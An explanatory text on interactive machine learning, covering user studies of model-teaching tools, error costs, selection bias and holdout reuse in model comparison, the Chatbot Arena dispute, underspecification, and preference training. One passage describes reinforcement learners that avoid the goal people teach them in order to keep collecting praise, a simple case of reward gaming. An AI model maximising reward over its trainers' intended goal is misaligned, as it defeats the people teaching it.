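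Training a model takes time up front, so it isn't worth doing for small jobs. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) describes a study in which twelve people made groups of social network contacts, either by hand or with ReGroup, a program that suggests more members after each choice. Working by hand was fine for small groups, but ReGroup worked best for larger and more varied ones. Dudley and Kristensson cite a bigger job, reviewing medical research, in which a system cut the reviewers' workload by about 40% by using a model's predictions to mark papers as irrelevant.

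### Seeing the model and going back

People can only correct mistakes that they notice, so it matters what the display shows them. In CueFlik, a person teaches a program a visual concept, such as portraits, by labelling image-search results as matching or not. The usual display shows every image, sorted by the model's score. An experiment described in a 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues compared this with showing only the best and worst matches. With the shorter display, people judged the model's quality faster and trained significantly better models. In a later experiment, the researchers chose images that both summarised the model and would be useful to label, and people's models improved again.

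"Provide effective data representations" is one of six principles that Dudley and Kristensson propose for designing interactive learning tools. The CueFlik results are good evidence for this principle, because people trained better models when the researchers changed what was on the screen.

In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) next let people compare models and change their minds. They added a history of earlier models to CueFlik, with functions to undo an action, remove labels or return to a previous version. People used these functions. They performed more actions than they did without them, but made better models of difficult concepts in the same amount of time. One participant said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

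Undo is useful because people can't easily predict what a label will do. Suppose the head of support moves ten complaints about account-closure fees into the cancellation folder, and the model starts moving ordinary complaints about fees there too. With undo, she can remove the ten labels and try three clearer ones. Otherwise, she has to find more examples to correct the model, and those may have side effects of their own. Undo makes labels easy to revise, so it makes sense in almost any tool of this kind.

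### Choosing and combining models

A clustering may have no score to improve, as the protein project showed. In *Interactive Clustering with a High-Performance ML Toolkit*, Jiang and Canny point out that people who cluster data often have to balance competing goals, while most algorithms optimise a single narrow one. People can correct a clustering with constraints, as Cohn and colleagues proposed, or choose from a set of finished clusterings, as in *Meta Clustering*.

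Adding constraints suits an expert who finds the current clustering mostly right and can point to the misplaced items. Choosing from a set of clusterings is better for an expert who can recognise a good clustering but can't say what is wrong with a bad one. However, it takes more computation at the start, and the set may not include the clustering she wants. In that case, she could pick the nearest one and correct it with constraints.

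A person can also combine models instead of choosing one. Suppose one email model reads the words and another looks at the customer's history. They score the same email like this:

| | Billing | Technical fault | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| History model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 90% word model, 10% history model | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

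With equal weights, the email goes to technical faults. If the person gives the word model 90% of the weight, it goes to billing. EnsembleMatrix, a tool from 2009, lets people change the weights of several models by dragging a point inside a polygon. They immediately see the effect in a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted one. Each cell counts one kind of correct or incorrect prediction. People can also split the categories into two sets and weight the models differently for each, which helps when one model is good at telling animals apart and another is good at furniture.

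In its user study, people at a software company combined eight existing image classifiers for a benchmark with 101 kinds of object. Some were researchers with over eight years' experience, while others had only taken university courses in machine learning. The five who completed the final task built combinations that classified an average of 87.8% of the test images correctly. The best single classifiers reached about 65%, a simple majority vote 72%, and the best published combination 87.82%. Amershi and colleagues point out that people matched the published results in a session of about an hour.

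The study had no comparison group that spent the same hour using ordinary tools, so it can't show how much of this success came from the interface. All the participants were interested in machine learning, and someone like the head of support might find a 101-by-101 table hard to use. One participant did very well on the training images but less well on the test images because he had split the categories into sets that were too small.

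Weighting also can't add information that all the models lack. If every model scores billing above cancellation for an email, so will every weighted average of them. Das, Cashman and colleagues raise a related concern in *BEAMES* about tools that let people adjust only one model, since a different model might fit the task better. An expert using such a tool might spend an hour improving a model that a practitioner should have replaced.

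### Saying which errors matter

A model can assign the right probabilities to the possible answers and still make the wrong decision for the people who use it. Suppose a weather model gives a 45% chance of cloud without rain, a 35% chance of rain and a 20% chance of sun. If all errors are equally bad, it should predict cloud. But someone planning an outdoor party would rather prepare for rain that never comes than get soaked.

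Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification*, use a standard rule from decision theory to account for this:

expected cost of predicting j = sum over all true classes i of (probability of i × cost of predicting j when the truth is i)

The model then predicts the class with the lowest expected cost. Correct predictions have zero cost here, and the last column doubles the cost of failing to predict rain when it rains.

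| Prediction | All errors cost 1 | Missing rain costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 | 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90 |
| Rain | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |
| Sunny | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15 |

The prediction changes from cloudy to rain without retraining the model or changing its probabilities. This happens once missing rain is weighted more than 0.45 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.29, times as heavily as another error. But the model also gives more false alarms. If its probabilities are accurate, it would now be wrong on 65% of days like this one instead of 55%.

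Few people can give exact costs for a classifier's errors, such as saying that missing rain is twice as bad as missing sunshine. The number of costs also grows quickly, from six for three classes to ninety for ten. Kapoor and colleagues therefore built ManiMatrix, which lets people adjust the confusion matrix instead. If the matrix shows six cloudy days classified as rain, the person can click a down arrow on that cell to ask for five. The program searches for costs that produce this change while disturbing the rest of the matrix as little as possible, then shows the new matrix with the changed cells in colour. The person can also mark another cell that should preferably go up or down. If the program can't find suitable costs, it reports that the request isn't feasible.

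Sixteen people tried both ManiMatrix and a version in which they typed the costs into a table. Some tasks gave them a target matrix to match, and others asked them to raise or lower the numbers in certain cells as far as they could. They had two minutes for each three-class problem and four minutes for each six-class problem. They took an average of 103.7 seconds with ManiMatrix and 141.8 seconds with the cost table. Kapoor and colleagues also measured how far the matrix moved in the desired direction. As a percentage of the number of examples, it moved 14.4% with ManiMatrix and 9.7% with the cost table. Moving from three classes to six slowed people down significantly only when they used the cost table.

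The true time difference is probably larger, because people ran out of time about twice as often with the cost table, and the researchers recorded the time limit as their finishing time. Amershi and colleagues describe the participants as machine-learning novices, but according to the original study, all sixteen had worked on at least one machine-learning project and half were researchers. The study also gave people their goals, so it shows that they could reach a matrix someone else had specified. A support manager has to decide for herself how many misfiled billing questions she would accept to save one cancellation.

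ManiMatrix is most useful when the model's probabilities are good but people disagree with how it weighs different errors. If the model gives a cancellation email almost no chance of being a cancellation, catching it would require weighting missed cancellations so heavily that many other emails would end up in the cancellation folder too. That model needs better features or data.

### Correcting the model's reasons

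A corrected label shows that a model was wrong but not why. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a colleague's email about baseball that a model has filed under work. The user can relabel it as personal, but the new label doesn't show that the model should rely on the word "baseball" rather than on the colleague's name.

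People seem willing to give this kind of information. In an experiment described by Amershi and colleagues, researchers showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, including suggestions to add new features and to give some features more or less weight.

*Explanatory debugging* lets people make such corrections directly. EluciDebug, the first program to use the method, shows which words the model uses to separate work emails from personal ones and how much each word counts. The user can then raise or lower the importance of a word, add one that the model has ignored, or remove one that it shouldn't use. The program works with *naive Bayes*, a simple method that multiplies the evidence from each word. With two equally common folders, the calculation is

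odds of folder A = product over all words in the email of (frequency of the word in A ÷ frequency of the word in B)

Suppose a model sorts emails into news and résumés. "Job" is three times as common in the news folder, and "experience" is twice as common in the résumé folder. An email containing both words has odds of 3 × ½ = 1.5 in favour of news, or a 60% chance of being news. If the user decides that "job" shouldn't favour news and sets its ratio to 1, the odds drop to 0.5 and the email moves to résumés.

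The same change affects every other email that contains "job". An article about employment figures might have odds of 3 from "job" and 0.8 from its other words, which multiply to 2.4 in favour of news. After the correction, its odds fall to 0.8, so it moves to the résumé folder too, even though the user never looked at it.

Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which users of a similar tool had this problem. They could ask why the model had chosen one folder over another and adjust a bar chart of the words behind its choice. Most participants significantly improved their models' accuracy, but all of them had difficulties. They struggled to choose which of several thousand words to adjust, and then to understand why changing one word affected emails that seemed unrelated.

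Teso and colleagues report that EluciDebug helped people understand the model better and adapt it to their needs more quickly. They also list its design principles. Explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user, every correction should be easy to reverse, and the program should always act on feedback, because people may stop giving it if nothing happens. These aims can conflict, since a complete explanation of a model that uses thousands of words is too long to read, while a short one may leave out the word that caused the mistake. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles.

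The extra work is most worthwhile when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Teso and colleagues mention image classifiers that rely on watermarks, which happen to appear mainly on pictures of one class. Such a model can score well on held-out images with the same watermarks, so more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem. With some newer methods, an expert can see which pixels the model relied on and mark the ones it should ignore. Training then penalizes the model for using them.

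### How people actually teach

Learning algorithms often treat the person as an *oracle*, a source that gives a correct answer to every query. In one experiment described by Amershi and colleagues, people taught a robot new concepts with examples. When the robot used active learning and chose all the questions itself, it learned faster, but people found the constant questions annoying. Some said they had turned their brains off or lost track of what they were teaching. Another group reported similar reactions to a film recommender that used active learning.

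The robot researchers then tested two versions of the robot that asked fewer questions. One asked only under certain conditions, which took account of how good the person's own examples were. The other could ask only after the person said, "Do you have any questions?" Both learned as fast as the robot that asked constantly, and people preferred both versions to a robot that asked constantly or never asked. Of the two, people preferred the one that let them decide when the robot could ask.

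The robot became less annoying without learning more slowly, at least on the small concepts in the experiment. For the email model, the equivalent would be a button that the head of support could press when she has ten minutes to spare, to see the emails with the most uncertain predictions. The button would also apply Dudley and Kristensson's principle "Engage the user". In another example of engaging users, people on the film site MovieLens gave more ratings when they learned how much their ratings would help others, and more still when the message was about people with similar tastes rather than the whole community.

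In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward. When people give the rewards, they tend to praise more than they criticise. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments in which this bias made many programs avoid the goal people were trying to teach them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user is teaching a simulated frog to reach some water, and the exercise ends when it arrives. She gives the frog an average of 0.5 points per step, because she encourages it even when it wanders, and 5 points when it arrives. If the frog reaches the water in five steps, it collects 5 × 0.5 + 5 = 7.5 points. If it wanders for 100 steps, it collects 50 points. A program that maximises its total reward will therefore learn to stay away from the water.

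One solution is to make the program consider only the immediate reward. Steps towards the water usually earn more praise than steps away from it, so the frog goes to the water. The same researchers later developed an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward. The resulting programs handled changes in their surroundings and unfamiliar situations better than those that considered only the immediate reward.

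People also use rewards to say things that the algorithm can't interpret. In another experiment, participants taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it positive or negative rewards. They could attach a reward to an object, but the instructions said that they couldn't tell the robot what to do next. Some still rewarded an empty bowl that the robot was about to pick up. They meant the reward as advice, but the algorithm treated it as a judgement of something the robot had already done. After the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm to accept advice, the robot learned significantly better.

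Dudley and Kristensson's advice for such cases is "Capture intent rather than input". ReGroup shows how hard that can be. When a user picks someone further down the list of suggested contacts, the program treats the people she skipped as probable non-members. This saves her from rejecting them one by one, but Dudley and Kristensson warn that an example the user didn't choose isn't necessarily a counterexample. She may not have noticed a name, or may have planned to come back to it.

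People's idea of the task can also change while they label. The head of support might file "refund me or I'm leaving" under billing for the first hundred emails, then decide that such customers need the cancellation team, so that her old labels contradict her new ones. Simard and colleagues describe the same problem with book reviews. If someone decides halfway through that magazine reviews should count too, much of the existing data may need new labels. This is especially expensive in a slow process, where teams order large batches of labels to avoid repeating the cycle. In ICE, the person labeling can find and change her earlier decisions herself.

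Dudley and Kristensson recommend making the goals and constraints of the task explicit. A written rule about threats to leave would help the head of support label emails consistently. It would help even more if several people shared the labelling, because people can label the same examples quite differently. But she may not realise she needs the rule until the model shows her a difficult email, and then both the rule and the old labels have to change.

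Researchers agree less about how much to tell people while they label. Dudley and Kristensson recommend helping users understand the model's uncertainty and confidence. Yet in two studies that Amershi and colleagues describe, people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the model's prediction, but not its uncertainty. The participants sorted strangers' emails, judged whether strangers were interruptible, and labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. Seeing the model's uncertainty may still help people decide which emails to check, even if it doesn't help them choose the right folder.

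### When people adapt to the model

In a fast loop, the person changes along with the model. Researchers call this *co-adaptation*. One example is Wekinator, a program for making musical instruments controlled by gestures. A musician records pairs of gestures and sounds, such as a raised arm with a high note and a lowered arm with a low one, and a neural network learns to produce sounds for the positions in between. The musician then plays the instrument, hears what is wrong and records more examples.

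Amershi and colleagues report that students who used Wekinator in a course on music and computer science learned to notice noise in their examples and to give clearer ones. Some also changed their goals to fit what the program could learn. A professional cellist who was training Wekinator to recognise her bowing discovered that her articulation was less precise than she had believed, and she could then work on it.

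Changing the goal is often fine in music, where an unplanned instrument may be better than the planned one. It is riskier when other people depend on the original goal. If the model can't distinguish customers who intend to cancel from those who are only threatening to, the head of support may gradually decide that the difference doesn't matter. She'll be happier with the model, and it will agree with her labels more often, but the company will still lose the customers who intended to cancel.

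This makes interactive systems hard to evaluate. Boukhelifa and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on them from 2012 to 2017 and found that most evaluated only one aspect, such as the algorithm or the user's experience. Measures of satisfaction can't show whether a person reached her goal or replaced it with an easier one. In the MovieLens study of a tool that let people ask for films "like this, but less violent", 89% of participants liked the tool. That is a good reason to offer it, but doesn't show that it found better films. A simple precaution is to write down the goal and set aside some examples before training begins, then have someone who hasn't used the model label them.

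### The price of speed

A designer can teach a quick but less accurate model and later replace it with a stronger one. Fails and Olsen suggest training the stronger model offline, using the painted pixels and the classifications that the designer has approved. The designer still gets quick responses while teaching, because the slower algorithm runs only afterward. The new model may make different mistakes, so someone has to check it too.

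The tools in these experiments also used much smaller models than many current systems do. Retraining a large language model after every click isn't practical, so people usually steer one by writing prompts or comparing its answers. People's habits as teachers, such as losing patience with constant questions, may carry over to these systems more readily than the timings from Crayons or ManiMatrix. That still needs testing with current models, because someone who can explain a mistake in a sentence might teach quite differently from someone who can only click on it.

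Knowing when to stop training is also hard. Dudley and Kristensson contrast training with computer-aided design, where a part is finished once the designer has fully specified it. A model can nearly always get better at something, and 100% accuracy may be neither possible nor desirable. In the ManiMatrix study, people sometimes finished with a worse confusion matrix than one they had reached earlier. A version history would let them return to the best one, but only if they could recognise it.

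Crayons gave users no guidance about which pixels to label or when they were done. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Brigham Young University, addresses this gap by combining active learning with an estimate of the model's accuracy as a measure of completion. ICE also shows accuracy estimates, which it calculates on held-out labels.

Such estimates can be misleading when people choose examples because the model got them wrong. Suppose the head of support has labelled 300 emails, most of them difficult ones that she noticed in the wrong folder. The model might get 70% of these right but 92% of ordinary emails, so she would keep working on a model that was already good enough. If she labels only obvious examples found by searching for "refund", the estimate can be too high and she might stop too soon. To learn how well the model handles next week's inbox, she needs a random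 sample of emails, labelled without looking at the model's answers.

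## Comparing candidate models without being misled

A random sample of emails gives a fair estimate of one model's accuracy. But when a team uses the same sample to pick the best of many *candidates* (the trained versions it might release), the winner's score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Suppose the engineer in the email example compares candidates on 1,000 of the company's 2,000 held-out emails and sets the other 1,000 aside. The winner will probably score lower on the second 1,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

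### Why the best score is too high

Imagine that fifty candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would file 80% of all such emails correctly. On 1,000 test emails, each candidate gets about 800 right, but the exact number depends on which emails happen to be in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

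If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the fifty scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 2.8 points, above the true value. The engineer sees 82.8% accuracy for the winner but should expect only 80% on the locked emails. Statisticians call this *selection bias*. It affects any choice among many options, including fifty versions of a language model prompt. The table gives the expected excess, in percentage points, when every candidate's true accuracy is 80%.

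| Candidates tested | 1,000 test emails | 10,000 test emails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Real candidates usually share training data and often an algorithm, so they tend to get the same emails wrong, which makes the bias smaller. If all fifty failed on the same 200 emails, their scores would be identical and choosing the highest would add no bias. When all the scores are equally correlated, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − correlation), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 2.8 points to 1.4. An unusually easy sample can still raise all the scores together, but that doesn't favour one candidate over another.

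Candidates also differ in true accuracy, so the one with the highest score is often still the best choice. However, it would be a mistake to promise the head of support 82.8% accuracy.

Shared errors also make it easier to compare two candidates. Suppose A files 820 of the 1,000 emails correctly and B files 805. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be luck. But suppose A alone is right on 30 emails, B alone on 15, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. The standard error is then only 0.7 points, less than half the gap.

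In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used a *paired test* of this kind on a photo-rating contest from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They compared the top submission with each of the next nine. After they corrected for making nine comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

### When each test shapes the next candidate

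In practice, the engineer chooses the fifty candidates one at a time. She tests one, sees that a new feature raised the score, keeps the feature and tries a variation. This is *adaptive reuse*, in which each choice depends on earlier results from the same test data. Her choices gradually fit the test emails, although the model never trains on them. Fitting chance patterns in a sample that won't recur in new data is called *overfitting*.

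Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how misleading test scores can be. For example, an attacker could submit 100 lists of random guesses for 1,000 test emails that each belong in one of two folders. About half the lists will score above 50%. The attacker keeps those and, for each email, chooses the folder that most of them picked. Every remaining list is slightly better than chance on these emails, so the combined list should score about 57%, or about 64% if the attacker starts with 400 lists. On any other emails, it will still be right only half the time.

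For k tests on n examples, the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k ÷ n). If the analyst had fixed all the candidates in advance, the error would grow much more slowly with k, in proportion to √(log k ÷ n).

People can also overfit this way without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features. All the data were random, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. As a seemingly careful check, the analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and in the same direction. A classifier built from 500 of these features still scored over 63% on both sets.

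Their solution is the *reusable holdout*, which puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares the model's accuracy on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst could have calculated that number herself, so she learns only that the model hasn't overfitted noticeably. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out its exact value.

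With a threshold of about four points, Thresholdout would report 91% for a model with 91% training accuracy and 89% held-out accuracy. For a model with 97% training accuracy and 84% held-out accuracy, it would report a figure near 84%. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-data experiment, but its answers can be four points off, so they don't help in choosing between candidates one point apart.

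The mathematical guarantee also requires about five million held-out examples to keep errors below five points across 50 tests with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say the values in the proof aren't meant to be used directly.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is designed for competitions. A participant's displayed score changes only when a new submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the previous best appears again. Here is how this works with a margin of one point and scores rounded to the nearest point:

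| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.4% | 80% |
| Second | 80.9% | 80% |
| Third | 81.3% | 81% |
| Fourth | 81.8% | 81% |
| Fifth | 82.6% | 83% |

The participant can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse, so she can't build on small, lucky gains. The limit on the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the holdout set. Going from a thousand submissions to a million therefore raises the limit by only about a quarter.

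Another version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically with a paired test. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from the photo contest, the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. The protection is weaker if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

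An engineer can get some of the same protection without special software. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use held-out data only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. The engineer would have to treat a small gain, such as 0.2 points, as no gain, which is hard after working on a feature for a week.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

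Researchers tuned image classifiers on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost ten years, so those sets are a good place to look for damage from repeated use. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of much smaller pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

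Later models generally lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If reusing the old test had caused these drops, the later models should have lost the most, because researchers had done more tuning by the time they built them. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the top model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

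Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they almost reproduced the original ImageNet scores. The old test sets were therefore good for ranking models but overestimated accuracy on new photographs, even those collected in nearly the same way.

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which is used to decide the winner. When the division is random, neither part should be systematically harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting.

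They also looked at the submissions with the highest public scores, which should be the most overfitted. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the biggest gaps between public and private scores among the top 10% of submissions were about one point, and in one of these contests the private scores were higher. In statistical tests, they found more large gaps than their simple model of chance predicted, so there may have been some overfitting, but not enough to change the main conclusions.

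The average gap was unusually large in five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues attribute this to very small test sets or non-random splits of the data. One contest had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting from reusing a test set. With that many, fifty independent candidates would produce an expected excess of only 0.9 points, so their results fit the earlier calculation. The email company has a tenth as many examples for comparing candidates, so its risk of overfitting is greater.

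Deliberately tuning a model to raise its public score can still mislead a participant. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking finished eighth. It had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. That score had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private results.

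### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Selection bias can also mislead the public when a company chooses which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

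In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they released. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants from January to March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality. The paper also reports simulations, but its results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

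In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the ranking, objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily. By its estimate, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also says that any company may test several variants, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

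The overlap shows that the difference could easily be noise, but noise causes selection bias, so this doesn't answer the main criticism. The copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. Choosing the best of 27 identical models at that stage would add about 20 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, as one would expect after more votes. Both sides' estimates can therefore be right at different stages of testing, although the simulated gain of 100 points looks much too high for noise alone.

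New votes are a good remedy, because they come from people who had no part in the selection. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena plans to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have arrived. Even then, some of the advantage could remain. If the operators pool 3,000 old votes that have an 11-point excess with 2,000 new votes that don't, the score would still be about 6.6 points too high.

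New votes also can't correct for a model tuned to the tastes of the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues found that replacing 70% of a model's training mixture with Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so it can't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

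Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena is defending its own product. Simon Willison, writing on his weblog, was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address companies choosing the best of many unpublished scores. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many a company can test, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Publishing even just the number of variants would help, because readers could then estimate how much of a small lead might be luck.

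### When an expert repeats the data

A domain expert can cause a related error by giving the model the same evidence twice. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the word "switch" is a sign that a customer is cancelling or a coincidence in the old emails. The training data favour a real connection by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. She asks the head of support, who agrees that "switch" is a strong sign, and enters this answer as further evidence of equal strength. The odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 94%.

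That would be correct if the head of support had learned this from years of phone calls. But if she had learned it from browsing the same training emails, or from a chart of the model's most important words, her answer would add no information and the correct probability would still be 80%. Asking her to be honest wouldn't solve the problem, because she might sincerely believe she was drawing on experience.

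Interactive tools make this more likely because they show people the data and the model's reasoning. As a precaution, the engineer can ask for the expert's views before showing her either. The engineer can also record which emails and charts the expert has seen, and give less weight to later answers that might have come from them.

This precaution applies to test data too. If the head of support reads the misfiled emails in the held-out set and suggests words that would help the model file them correctly, the new score on that set will be too high, even if the engineer never looks at those emails. Her suggestions may be excellent, but the engineer needs other emails to test them on.

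### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models in the same Rashomon set may behave differently once customers change how they write, and even an accurate test score may not reveal this. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can be trained identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

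D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Their average accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two of these models gave different answers about 16% of the time.

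With underspecification, the training data don't determine which pattern the model learns, so one training run may produce a reliable model and the next an unreliable one. This differs from a fault that every model learns from the data, such as relying on watermarks or, in a case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions.

The researchers found similar variation in medical models. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of pictures didn't explain the difference. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in how well they worked on different skin types. This evidence is weaker because chance could explain most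 of the variation, and only one skin type showed a clearer pattern.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for such differences with *stress tests*, which check particular kinds of behaviour. The engineer could compare accuracy for business and private customers, or test the model on emails with typing errors. She could also change a customer's name and check that the email stays in the same folder. Training the same design with several seeds would show whether a good result depends on luck. But if she picks the best of fifty seeds by its stress-test score, that score will also be too high, so she needs to check the chosen model on new examples.

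### A procedure for choosing a candidate

The engineer should divide her data before training the first candidate. She puts 1,000 held-out emails in a comparison set and 1,000 in a sealed test set, and keeps all emails from the same customer in the same set. A colleague holds the labels for the sealed set so nobody can run a quick check on it. The team also writes down what a candidate must achieve.

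She then logs every candidate she tests, including the failures and the runs she stopped early. Each entry gives the data version, the settings, the seed, the scores and the reason for the next change. Without the failures, a colleague would see one model with 82.8% accuracy and could not tell that it was the best of fifty. The log also shows when the team has used the comparison set so much that they should replace it.

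Overall accuracy isn't enough to choose between models, because a rare but important group hardly affects it. If 2.5% of emails are cancellations, as in the company's training data, a test set of 1,000 contains only about 25. A model that catches 20 of them has a measured success rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. To reduce that margin to five points, the team needs about 250 cancellations. It can collect extra ones for a separate test, but it should leave them out of the overall accuracy calculation because they would make cancellations far too common.

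When the engineer has chosen one candidate, her colleague runs the sealed test once. Suppose the company requires 90% accuracy and the candidate scores 91%. With 1,000 emails, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 93%, so the team should decide beforehand whether a result like this is good enough. If the candidate fails and the engineer uses the result to improve it, the sealed set becomes part of the comparison set, and she needs a new sealed set. Even if the candidate passes, the team needs an A/B test to find out how customers will respond.

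After release, the team should add observed failures to its tests so that later candidates don't repeat them. But it shouldn't compare the old and new models on those failures alone, because the old model got all of them wrong. If both models are 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the new model would get about 80% of those emails right and look much better, despite being no more accurate overall. The team therefore also needs to test both models on a new random sample of recent emails.

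## Changing how a language model behaves

Suppose the email company now uses a language model to draft replies, and the drafts promise refunds too freely. The engineer can train the model further, which changes its weights. She can also edit the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it writes, by adding a line such as "Never promise a refund unless the customer's plan allows one." The edit takes seconds and doesn't change the weights, so she can delete the line if it doesn't help. Training takes days or weeks, but it can teach the model things nobody knows how to put into an instruction, such as what makes a reply sound sincere.

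### Training on comparisons

There is no single correct reply, so the engineer can't score replies the way she scored the choice of a folder. She could ask people to rate replies out of ten, but one person may give a six to a reply that another would give an eight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots. They found that people were much more consistent when comparing two attempts than when scoring one.

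Training on preferences starts with comparisons. For example, the model writes two replies to the same email, and a person picks the better one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes how annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

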